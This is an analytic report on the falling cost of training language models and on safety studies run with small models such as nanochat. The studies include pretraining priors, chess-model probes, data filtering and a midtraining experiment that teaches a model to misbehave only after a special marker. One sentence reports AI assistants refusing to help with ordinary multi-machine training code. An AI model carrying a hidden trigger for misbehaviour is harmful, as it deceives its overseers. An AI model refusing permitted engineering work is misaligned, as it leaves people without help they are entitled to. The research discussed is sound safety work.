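Pretraining text contains many accidental patterns, and a model may learn some of them. Minder built his models to find out how pretraining choices carry over into later stages of training. Models with and without the planted correlations went through nanochat's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a consistent difference between the finished chat models should come from those correlations.

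Minder puts the chance variation in CORE scores from run to run at about 0.0165, more than ten times the gap between his two base models.

*pretraining-priors-d26-rl* reports one pass of reinforcement learning over the GSM8K mathematics problems. Each of the 467 steps used 16 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the stage took 66 minutes on one eight-chip server. The control model's score rose from 1.7% to 16.8%, while the treated model reached 13.7%. Minder ran this stage only once per model, so the three-point difference may be due to chance. The control model also remained bad at plain arithmetic, answering 58 when Minder asked it for 23 plus 58.

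Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would together have taken about four and a half hours per model, if pretraining ran at nanochat's usual efficiency. At $24 an hour, the two models together would have cost a little over $200, not counting repeats and failed runs. The model cards include results on general ability but not on whether the planted correlations changed the models' behaviour. The two models are good evidence that a controlled experiment covering every stage of training is now cheap, but they don't yet support a safety finding.

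The research question also has to suit a weak model. *pretraining priors d26 sft* describes the chat version as essentially unable to do school mathematics or write working code.

### A chess model with a readable board

Researchers disagree about whether language models build an internal picture of what a text describes or only learn surface patterns. This is hard to test with ordinary text, because nobody can list everything the picture should contain. It is easier with chess, because the moves played so far determine what is on every square.

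Kenneth Li and colleagues had already tested this with the board game Othello. Their small GPT tracked the board when they trained it on randomly generated games, but the method worked poorly on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the model had seen too few human games, about 130,000 compared with 20 million randomly generated ones. He first tried fine-tuning open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters but gave up almost immediately because of the cost. He then used nanoGPT to train much smaller models from scratch, which "basically worked on the first try".

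*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, trained on 16 million human chess games. The games were written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules. The larger model took 38 hours to train on four gaming graphics cards. It processed about 61 billion characters, counting repeats, so the 6*ND* formula gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about half the compute of the first nanochat run. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and had a win rate of 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, roughly the level of a club player.

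To look for the board inside the model, Karvonen used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For each square, the probe calculates

*P* = softmax(*A* · *W*)

where *A* is the list of 512 numbers that one layer of the network produces, *W* is a table of weights that the probe learns, and *P* gives probabilities for the 13 possible contents of the square (12 kinds of piece, or nothing). A probe this simple can't work out the position from the moves, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the work. The best probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. That baseline is high partly because so many squares are empty.

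The first write-up reported 99.2% accuracy per square, and a reader objected in *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*. The arithmetic is right. A board has 64 squares, so an error rate of 0.8% means an average of about half a wrong square per board, and if no board has more than one error, about half of the boards contain a mistake. At 99.6%, the average is about a quarter of a square, so at least 74% of boards must be completely right. The internal board is still good, but less impressive than the percentage of squares suggests.

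An accurate probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the information. To test this, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the internal board by subtracting the corresponding numbers, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The deletion raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board missing that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, which shows that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

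He found that the model also estimates the players' skill. In games that started with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the larger model's internal activity raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The random opening had probably led the model to estimate that the players were weak and to play at that level. A poor result in a safety test may therefore reflect the skill level implied by the prompt rather than the most the model can do.

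Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg, participants in ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, later found a flaw in the 25-million-parameter model. It relied on the "+" that chess notation adds to a move giving check. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf reports a follow-up by a team at the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford. In positions with a check, 99.3% of the model's moves were legal when the text included the symbol and 57.6% when the team removed it. After the team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 games without the symbol, the figures were 97.9% with it and 92.2% without it.

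This complicates Karvonen's result, because a network can hold a nearly correct board and still use a shortcut for a particular decision. Finding the right information inside a model therefore doesn't show that every decision depends on it. The repair is less certain, because similar fine-tuning sometimes ruined the model. When the team removed the "x" that marks captures, the share of legal moves fell below 50%, and Yusuf suggests the fine-tuning set-up may have been unsuitable. The team also hasn't yet found how the repaired model detects checks.

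### Removing medicine as a stand-in for weapons

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering individual tokens from its training text. They didn't have the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

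They trained a small classifier to mark each token as medical or not. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. The comparison models had either no filtering or ordinary filtering of whole documents. All the models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, the text that the first nanochat used.

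Rathi and Radford compare their model's design with modded-nanogpt, the code for the nanoGPT speedrun. The model is a GPT-2 with several newer parts, and each layer's width is 64 times the number of layers, as in nanochat. They do not name the training program, so the model resembles those in the minimal codebases and may also share their code. They also tried Muon, the method nanochat uses to adjust most of its parameters, but went back to an older method when their larger models came out undertrained.

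They measured the effect by estimating how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. It was 7,000 times less for the largest model with medical tokens replaced, and about 30 times less for document filtering. The first figure seems to rest partly on extrapolation, since the smallest model in the series used only about 900 times less computing than the largest by the 6*ND* formula. It is therefore less certain than the finding that replacing tokens had a larger effect than filtering documents.

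The filtered models scored close to guessing on medical exams and almost normally on other subjects, though slightly lower in biology. Rathi and Radford also compared them with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a process meant to erase a subject after training. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to retrain the filtered model with tokens replaced as to retrain the unlearned model.

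After some refusal training, the model with tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, despite its lack of medical knowledge, and it still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused medical and ordinary questions almost equally often.

Only the 1.8-billion-parameter models were useful for the exams, because smaller ones scored at chance even without filtering, so a filter couldn't lower their scores. If the largest models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, each took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, ten times the first nanochat run. At nanochat's efficiency and price, each would take 29 hours and cost about $700, or about $2,750 for the four versions. One server could still handle this, but the many smaller models, the classifiers and the trial runs add to the time and cost.

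### Studies that needed more than a minimal codebase

The larger studies needed either a model with more knowledge or one that could respond sensibly to a scenario. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion parameters because filtering out biological weapons knowledge is informative only if the unfiltered model has that knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, used models of the same size, and a much weaker model might not have understood its scenarios. A single run would have taken more than three months on one eight-chip server, and the study compared several models.

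In *Safety Pretraining*, Pratyush Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful documents into safe versions and used pretraining to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model had only about 1.7 billion parameters, but it learned from roughly a trillion tokens, or nearly 600 per parameter, compared with 20 in the first nanochat. Testing refusals requires a model that could otherwise give a coherent answer, since a very weak one may look safe only because it doesn't understand the request.

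Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models of this size on 100 billion tokens. They added short moral reflections, written by another model, to 10% of the documents. Adversarial prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than against the model trained on ordinary text. After readers asked for error bars, the researchers added them and acknowledged that some differences between methods were within the margin of error. They also agreed that the safety tests were close to saturated, which makes the better methods hard to rank.

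Their results also limit what one can conclude from the filtering studies, because removing toxic documents, about 5% of the text, did not make the model safer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on different proportions of toxic text to explore whether more of it makes toxicity easier to control afterwards. Filtering seems to work for removing knowledge of a subject, but a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

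The table estimates the computing for the largest single run in each study with the 6*ND* formula.

| Study | Parameters | Training text | FLOP | Compared with the first nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | 50 million | 61 billion characters | 1.8 × 10^19 | half |
| Minder, nanochat control | 973 million | 7.35 billion tokens | 4.3 × 10^19 | about the same |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion | about 36 billion tokens | 4 × 10^20 | 10 times |
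| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 1.7 billion | 100 billion tokens | 1 × 10^21 | 27 times |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 1.7 billion | about 1 trillion tokens | 1 × 10^22 | 270 times |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10^22 | 540 times |

Continuing to train a finished model can be much cheaper than any of the bottom three. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) starts from the base version of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers trained it on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AI systems may misbehave after a special marker and behave normally everywhere else. They added 300 million tokens of replay data to prevent forgetting. Then they taught it to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on risky advice, to see whether the bad behaviour would appear only after the marker.

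Training on those 600 million tokens took at most 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about a fiftieth of the compute used for one run in *Alignment Pretraining*, even though the model was 17 times as large. This is the strongest argument for ranking open weights above training code when a research question requires a capable model. But the researchers adjusted every parameter, which usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.9 terabytes for this model. An 8×H100 node has only 0.64 terabytes, so the work requires several machines and software that can split a model between them, which nanochat can't do.

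### What outside researchers lack

*Let's have more partial insiders* lists the kinds of access that laboratory employees may have and that separate them from everyone else: a model's weights and internal activity, saved versions from different points in training, and the training data, reward models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Many useful researchers are "partial insiders", who have some of this access but not all.

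*AI labs can boost external safety research* suggests ways labs could help outside researchers, including early access to powerful models, permission to fine-tune them, and versions without the usual refusals. Someone who trains a nanochat model has this kind of access, but only to their own small model.

Kyle O'Brien, who wrote a post titled *Reducing the Resource Gap Between Lab and External Safety Researchers*, is now building Geodesic Research, which specialises in safety research that needs a lot of computing. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he explains that his team had to use simple models in *Alignment Pretraining* because of its computing budget at the time. The team has since been negotiating for more computing, which raises questions that public code would not settle. O'Brien wonders whether a contract with a European data centre is riskier than one with an American centre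 for a group that eventually wants to work with private models, and whether outside groups should pay for security certification so that laboratories will trust them.

Some safety researchers are unfamiliar with other training methods besides replay data. O'Brien regularly talks to researchers who haven't heard of midtraining as laboratories use the term, meaning a late stage of base-model training on selected data. His own team learned about it from a paper on Olmo 2, an open model, and he thinks they were among the first in the field to do so. Someone who learned only from the current nanochat might never come across the idea, because nanochat no longer has a midtraining stage. O'Brien recommends reading the detailed reports that a few developers publish with their models.

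### Routes into safety work

Building a small model may lead people into safety research, but the evidence is thin. Karvonen is the best example. He did his chess project over a Christmas break, listed himself as independent, and ended his write-up by saying he was looking for work. The paper was accepted at a research conference. Two years later, Rathi and Radford thanked him among their colleagues at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers. The project may have helped him get there, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether he would have entered the field anyway.

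The ARENA and Oxford projects suggest that Karvonen's chess model is useful for teaching newcomers, even if they never run nanoGPT, because it is small and well understood. Both teams were already on safety courses when they studied it, and they started from his published weights, so they didn't need to train a model.

These researchers mention fellowships more often than codebases. O'Brien, who had previously worked at Microsoft, called a summer fellowship at ERA, a programme in Cambridge, his gateway into full-time safety research. Rathi had support from MATS, another training programme, and from the Anthropic Fellows programme, which Minder also belonged to. These programmes can offer mentors, colleagues and sometimes computing power, which a codebase alone does not provide.

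### How much the code mattered

The code probably mattered most to Karvonen. He had already given up his first plan because chips were too expensive, and he had only a holiday to carry out his second. Using nanoGPT let him spend that time on chess data and probes. He still ran out of time for the experiments that changed the model's internal representation of the board, and did them later. Without nanoGPT, he could have used other public code, but he might have lost several days, which might have been enough to stop such a short project.

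nanochat saved Minder the work of joining pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing into one pipeline. He was also one of the lead researchers on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which used over twenty times as much computing per model, so he could very likely have managed without it. The benefit to him was speed.

Rathi and Radford were limited much more by computing than by code. They say their project would have taken about ten times as long without a colleague's help with computing. Radford was the lead author of the original GPT and GPT-2 papers and had little need for a teaching program to write a transformer. Tice and colleagues were also limited by their budget, and a shorter training program would not have let them train a larger model.

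Code becomes a serious obstacle again once a model no longer fits on one machine. Geodesic's researchers need software that keeps many chips busy, and O'Brien's complaints about AI assistants refusing to help concern this kind of work. A public codebase for training across several machines would probably help his team more than another readable program for a single machine, but it would also be more useful to anyone trying to build a powerful model.

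## What a small team can train, and for how much

Matching GPT-2 is the cheapest goal a small team can set, and Karpathy has recorded its price over several years. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he estimates that training the original cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. This covers only the rent for the final run. Like every later figure in the series, it leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

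### The price of GPT-2 quality

| Date | Machine | Hours | Rent per hour | Cost | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 | $256 | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| 2024 (llm.c) | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $28 | $672 | |
| October 2025 (nanochat) | 8 H100 chips | 12 | $24 | $288 | slightly above GPT-2 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | $24 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| 2 February 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 2.91 | $24 | $70 | 0.2578 |
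| 5 February 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 2.76 | $24 | $66 | 0.2602 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 2.02 | $24 | $48 | 0.2571 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 1.65 | $24 | $40 | 0.2626 |

3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reported the 2024 cost, and the October 2025 cost is calculated from the twelve hours Willison gave when nanochat came out. The rest come from nanochat's leaderboard, where the latest entry as of June 2026 was from 14 March, according to RepoPilot. Training can cost even less on spare capacity that the provider may take back at any moment. The nanochat README gives a price of about $15 for a two-hour run on such a machine.

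Part of the fall is due to cheaper hardware. Karpathy describes the 2019 machine as 32 chips, but $8 an hour was Google's price for a board of four, which it rated at about 4.2 × 10^14 operations a second. An H100 now rents for about $3 an hour and can do about 10^15. The price of an operation has therefore fallen by a factor of

(8 / 4.2) / (3 / 10) ≈ 6.3

The cost fell about 590-fold in total, from $43,000 to $73, so the remaining 93-fold must come from better software, training methods and data. Karpathy credits all of these but doesn't say how much each contributed.

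The later entries give a more detailed breakdown of why the cost fell. Between 2024 and January 2026, training time fell eightfold on the same machine, while its rent fell only from $28 to $24 an hour, so nearly all of the drop in cost came from methods and data. On 4 March, switching to ClimbMix, a public dataset from Nvidia, cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of 1.37. All the other improvements between late January and mid-March together helped about as much, cutting the time by a factor of 1.35. They included doing some calculations with eight-bit numbers, using larger batches, and changes that, according to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, an AI agent had found by experimenting on 12-layer models. The effects of data and code cannot be separated as cleanly for earlier years.

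Small differences between entries could be due to chance, but the general trend is too large for that. The 4 March run passed the threshold by 0.0006, and Minder estimated the chance variation between runs at 0.0165, so a second run of the same code could easily fail.

The trend also covers only one target. The cost fell about ninefold in the year and a half before January 2026, much faster than Karpathy's long-run average of 2.5-fold a year, but many people were tuning their code for exactly this test. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that the record time for the related nanoGPT speedrun has fallen even further, to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. Over the same period, the most expensive training runs became more expensive. The 2024 article about the $672 run already cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models then in training cost $1 billion.

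People can also train models at home, but it takes days or weeks. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025) describes getting close to the quality of the smallest GPT-2 in about 48 hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The largest GPT-2 is much harder to match this way. *nanochat d24 base champion* documents a 911-million-parameter nanochat model that trained for about 465 hours on an RTX 4070 and reached a CORE score of only 0.151.

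### Hugo Vergnes's $998 model

In September 2026, Hugo Vergnes, working alone, trained a model well beyond GPT-2's level. He wrote the training program in the evenings and debugged it on an RTX 5090 gaming card. He rented a machine with eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, for the final run. The model has 3.85 billion parameters and trained on 65.3 billion tokens in 43 hours, for $998. It has a CORE score of 0.384. Vergnes places the project in a "large, under-described region" between toy models and those that need a research laboratory.

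Nanochat inspired Vergnes, but he built a rather different program. A configuration file specifies each run, so he can swap the dataset or the optimizer by changing one line. Karpathy deliberately leaves a configuration system like this out of nanochat. Vergnes found that it took a little extra time at the start and proved worth it the first time training went wrong. Both choices seem right, since Karpathy was writing for learners and Vergnes for himself.

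The computing comes to

*C* ≈ 6 × (3.848 billion) × (65.3 billion) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 38 times as much compute as the first nanochat run used, for about 11 times the money. Most of the improvement in compute per dollar comes from the chips. Each B200 performed about 1.2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly two and a half times what nanochat gets from an H100, and cost about the same to rent, at $2.90 an hour.

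Vergnes also lists a version trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. It scored 0.338 on CORE after training on 57.3 billion tokens, which cost $820. The better version was trained on 14% more text, which would seldom raise a score that much, so the longer sequences probably helped too.

His comparison with nanochat contains some errors. It gives the depth-26 model about 561 million parameters and 11.2 billion training tokens, but these are the figures for the first release, which had a depth of 20. With the first release's formula, depth 26 gives

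49,152 × 26³ + 8,388,608 × 26 ≈ 1.08 billion parameters

The current code has a vocabulary half the size, which brings the same layers and tables down to 973 million parameters. But it also adds extra tables for each token, called value embeddings, in every second layer. At depth 24 these hold about 604 million parameters, according to *nanochat-d24*. At depth 26 they would hold 709 million, for a total of about 1.68 billion. The time and score in Vergnes's row do match a depth-26 run from February 2026, so he seems to have combined figures from two different models.

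Vergnes also misstates the size and cost of the depth-32 model. He lists about 1 billion parameters and about $1,000, but Karpathy's model has 1.88 billion parameters and cost about $800. Vergnes's model is still clearly better, but the depth-32 run used about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and Vergnes used three and a half times as much compute for a quarter more money. His result is good evidence that $1,000 buys more than it did a year earlier, but weak evidence that his program is better than nanochat.

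The $998 covers only the chip rental for that one run, not the gaming card or the evenings he spent working. Anyone who paid an engineer to do the same work would spend far more on the engineer than on the chips.

### Other models trained from scratch for under $10,000

Time was also the main requirement for Cristi Constantin, who trained a 340-million-parameter model only on text from before 1900. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) puts the cost at about $80 and says he worked on it every day for three months, mostly preparing the text. Instead of using Karpathy's programs, he had AI models write part of the training code and checked every function himself. Trip Venturella did use nanochat for a similar model, Mr. Chatterbox, which talks like a Victorian. Both models are fun, but neither is useful as a general assistant.

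Parameter count is a poor guide to quality at these prices. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. The model has 2.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 5.4 billion tokens, less than half the number used for the first nanochat.

Two research groups trained much more capable models for several thousand dollars. One, at Tsinghua University, trained Puro-2B on up to 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090 gaming cards. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best version cost less than $6,900 and performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. Chen estimates that about $4,400 would be enough to match Alibaba's previous model of that size. The savings came partly from cheap consumer cards, eight-bit calculations and careful ordering of the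 training text. Chen also used the full pipeline to study how the order of pretraining text affects a model after post-training, which would not have been possible with only the finished weights.

The other group, IST-DASLab in Austria, wanted to match the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using a model with 4 billion. *Speedrunning GPT3* puts the cost of the main run at between $5,600 and $10,000, depending on how one rents the chips. The model, CloverLM, comes close to GPT-3 on multiple-choice tests, but those tests don't measure how well it writes. The group claims no new technique. It trained with Quartet II, the four-bit method earlier tested on nanochat, but the rest of the program is a heavily modified version of one called ant, according to IST-DASLab's *CloverLM*. An efficiency method can therefore be tested on nanochat and then used to train a larger model, even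 if the larger model doesn't use nanochat's code.

The company Sapient's claims for HRM-Text are harder to assess. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens for $1,500 scores similarly on benchmarks to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters trained on at least 100 times as much text. Sapient used a network that repeats some of its calculations instead of a standard transformer, but it also trained only on pairs of instructions and answers, according to TheNote's *Researchers say they trained a foundation model from scratch for about $1,500*. Benchmarks also consist of questions and answers, so this kind of text may raise scores more than general ability. If larger models wrote many of the answers, some of the model's ability also comes from them. The lead researcher, Guan Wang, says it is "not yet a plug-and-play ChatGPT replacement", quoted in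 *1 500 to train a frontier ai model from scratch*.

In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (December 2026) trained models from scratch using only records of coding agents at work, then tested them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems to fix in public software projects. A model with 905 million parameters solved 34 of the tasks, and one with 22.8 million solved three. These parameter counts exclude the token embedding tables. The first nanochat, broadly similar in size to the larger model, could complete fewer than a tenth of the short Python exercises in HumanEval.

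Chai trained on records of how working agents found and fixed problems, and those agents presumably ran on much stronger models. So although Chai says he used no teacher, and no larger model guided the training, the method still passes on ability that somebody else paid for. The result suggests that a tiny model can be useful at one job if the right data exists, and here frontier models produced that data.

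### Cheap results that began from someone else's model

The best-known cheap results of 2025 started from models that were already pretrained. For s1, a group led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost around $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, then a few months old, on competition mathematics.

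Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter version used all of them, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as Vergnes's whole run. The $20 paid for bringing out an ability the model mostly had already, using examples from Gemini. Someone with only a training program and $20 could not have produced a model nearly as capable.

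TinyZero, a project from Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training cost under $30, and the model learned to check its attempts and try again. The project was a useful demonstration of a method that DeepSeek had just described, but the skill was limited to such puzzles. TinyZero was built on veRL, a reinforcement learning library, not on any of Karpathy's codebases.

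The Tiny Recursive Model is different, because one researcher at Samsung trained it from scratch. It has only 7 million parameters and cost a few hundred dollars in rented chips. In October 2025 it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, ahead of many language models thousands of times its size. It can't do anything else, including read a sentence. Like Chai's models, it shows that a low budget limits a team much less when the task is narrow.

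### Teams with millions of dollars

Small organisations with a few million dollars can now train models that compare well with the best open-weight models. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Ai2, was trained on about 1,000 H100s for 56 days, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its 32-billion-parameter model came close to the best open-weight models of that size in late 2025. Arcee, a company of about 30 people, spent around $20 million on its Trinity series. The largest Trinity model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 900 times as much as Vergnes's run. About half of the text was synthetic, so Arcee also relied to some extent on other models.

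Magic, which develops coding models, has made the strongest claim about efficiency. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model trained for about $500,000 predicts unseen code as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, using about a fiftieth of the compute. A model from a run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, did better than every open base model Magic tested. After brief reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved 75%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them.

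Magic chose to focus on code and AI research, and its model does worse than open ones on subjects such as local news. The $4 million covers only the last of several large runs. The three main runs before it used about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which would cost about $16 million at the same price per FLOP, not counting smaller experiments. Magic hasn't published its recipe, so another team with $4 million can't expect the same result.

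In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil announced that a single researcher, working with coding agents, had trained a code model in three and a half months for less than $10 million. The model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. The researcher wasn't allowed to use an existing training framework, and agents wrote more than 99% of the code. They looked at popular open-source projects as examples, according to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). A minimal codebase may have been among them, but nanochat's single-machine code would have helped little with running a cluster.

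Mirendil says it trained its model only on public data, without synthetic text or distillation (training on a stronger model's output). 字母榜 reports that the model had a loss of 0.222 when predicting code it hadn't seen, which is worse than Kimi K3's 0.193 but better than the base models from DeepSeek and Nvidia. It has had no post-training yet, so nobody knows how good an assistant or agent it would make.

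The project was less accessible than "one researcher" suggests. Mirendil's founders came from Anthropic, where one of them started the work on automating AI research, according to *mirendil building the system that builds systems*, a page by Kleiner Perkins, a Mirendil investor. The project also needed agents good enough to build a training system from scratch. 字母榜 concludes that the barrier has hardly come down, which seems right for money and judgement but too pessimistic about labour, since a project like this used to need dozens of engineers.

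| Case | Who | Cost | Level reached | Someone else's weights? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin, 2026 | one person | $80 | a novelty, far below the frontier | no | own, partly written by AI |
| Vergnes, 2026 | one person | $998 | well above GPT-2 | no | own, inspired by nanochat |
| Puro-2B, 2026 | university group | under $6,900 | near a small open model of 2024 | no | own |
| CloverLM, 2026 | university group | $5,600 to $10,000 | near GPT-3 on multiple choice | no | adapted from ant |
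| s1, 2025 | university group | about $20 | ahead of o1-preview in competition mathematics | yes | ordinary fine-tuning software |
| TinyZero, 2025 | university group | under $30 | good at one number game | yes | veRL |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | one researcher | a few hundred dollars | ahead of many large models on one puzzle test | no | own research code |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | non-profit | about $2.75 million | near the best open models of its size | no | own |
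| Trinity, 2026 | about 30 people | about $20 million | among the stronger open models | no | software for large clusters |
| Magic, 2026 | small company | $4 million for the last run | ahead of open base models on code | no | own |
| Mirendil, 2026 | one researcher and agents | under $10 million | second to Kimi K3 at predicting code | no | written by agents |

### What $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million buy

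To estimate what model a budget can train, we first estimate how much computing it buys. Vergnes got about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Puro-2B got about 2.4 × 10^18 if its best version used all 1.4 trillion tokens. Magic got about 4 × 10^17, probably because a large cluster is harder to keep busy than one machine. The estimates below use Vergnes's rate for the two smaller budgets and Magic's for the largest.

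These figures assume that the text is free and public and that nobody is paid. A team that copies a recipe known to work can spend its whole budget on one run, while a team that has to find its own recipe will need most of the money for experiments. The third column assumes that such a team has 15% left for the final run, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found.

| Budget | Whole budget on one run | 15% on the final run | Similar to |
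|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP | Vergnes's model, or about half the computing of nanochat at depth 32 |
| $100,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | three-quarters of the computing of SmolLM3, or slightly more than Puro-2B |
| $10 million | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | more than Kimi K2, or about half of Olmo 3's largest model |

With $1,000, a person can comfortably train a model as good as GPT-2, which is the weakest sense of "capable". The nanochat run that matches GPT-2 needs only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so the budget is enough even if most of it goes on failed experiments. It is not enough to train a general assistant that people would choose to rely on.

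A budget of $100,000 is enough for the second meaning, at least for simple tasks. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes its open model, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, as better than other models of its size, including Llama-3.2-3B. Chen estimates that reproducing it would cost over $700,000, so getting three-quarters of the way for $100,000 depends on the newer chips and on copying a recipe that works. A team that has to experiment should expect a model closer to Puro-2B, which could sort messages or summarise short texts after some post-training, though a free downloadable model would do these jobs better.

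With $10 million, a team can afford as much computing as was used to train Kimi K2, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2025, which was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by Magic's count. With good post-training, the resulting model would be a useful assistant and probably a competent programmer. It might also be capable in the third sense, giving real help with serious harm, in computer crime, where downloadable models already automate much of an attack. Whether it would help with a biological weapon depends more on the training data and the user's expertise than on the amount of computing. The team would still have less than a hundredth of the computing used to train Grok 4, so its model would not be at the frontier unless the team had methods that the largest companies lack.

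The $10 million estimate is also the least certain, since it assumes that the team can run a large cluster without wasting weeks on crashes. Mirendil's result suggests that a very small staff can do this, but Magic's early runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and the company needed almost two years to reach its current recipe.

### Which cases support the proliferation view

The from-scratch models that cost less than $10,000 support the proliferation view's claim that prices are falling. For that much, a university group can now match a level of capability that only a few companies could reach in 2020. But none of these models is as good as the ones anyone can download for free. Vergnes's project is the clearest case of a minimal codebase leading someone to train something bigger, and the resulting model is mainly useful to people who want to learn how training works.

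s1 and TinyZero are often mentioned in the same breath, but they support a different argument. Their low cost depended on Alibaba's weights and, for s1, on Gemini's reasoning as well. If all of Karpathy's code vanished, both projects could go ahead unchanged, whereas without open weights neither could. They are a reason to worry about the release of strong models, if one worries about such things, and not about teaching code.

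Mirendil and Magic come closest to what people fear, since both are small teams that trained strong models from scratch. But they also had millions of dollars and people with rare experience. Mirendil's case makes readable code look less important. If an agent can write a whole training system from an empty folder, a determined team has little need for nanochat, and it becomes more important to control access to the agent. 杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that Mirendil expects computing, data and judgement to replace specialist labour as the main limits, and that it expects teams in fields such as biomedicine may train base models on their own data.

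Cheap training could matter most for dangerous specialised models. The Tiny Recursive Model and Chai's coding models cost little or are very small, and they do one thing far better than their size would suggest. A dangerous specialised model might be similar, but these models had unusually good training data. The Tiny Recursive Model learned from puzzles with checkable answers, and Chai's models learned from a large supply of worked solutions from stronger agents. A biologist building a dangerous model would need data of comparable quality on that subject.

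## Whether methods found on small models help build large ones

IST-DASLab tested its four-bit training method on nanochat before using it for CloverLM, a larger model. If methods often carry over like this, people who improve small codebases also help build large models. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that has kept the code for nearly every improvement since May 2024.

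### The contest

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the target for a contest to train a language model in the least time on an 8×H100 node. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Karpathy's llm.c version of the smallest GPT-2 took 45 minutes to reach that loss on the same kind of machine.

The contest measures loss per token, using natural logarithms. A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token an average probability of

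*e*^(−3.28) ≈ 0.038

or about one in 27. (This is a geometric average, so a few very bad guesses count heavily.) The model has to achieve this over the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text.

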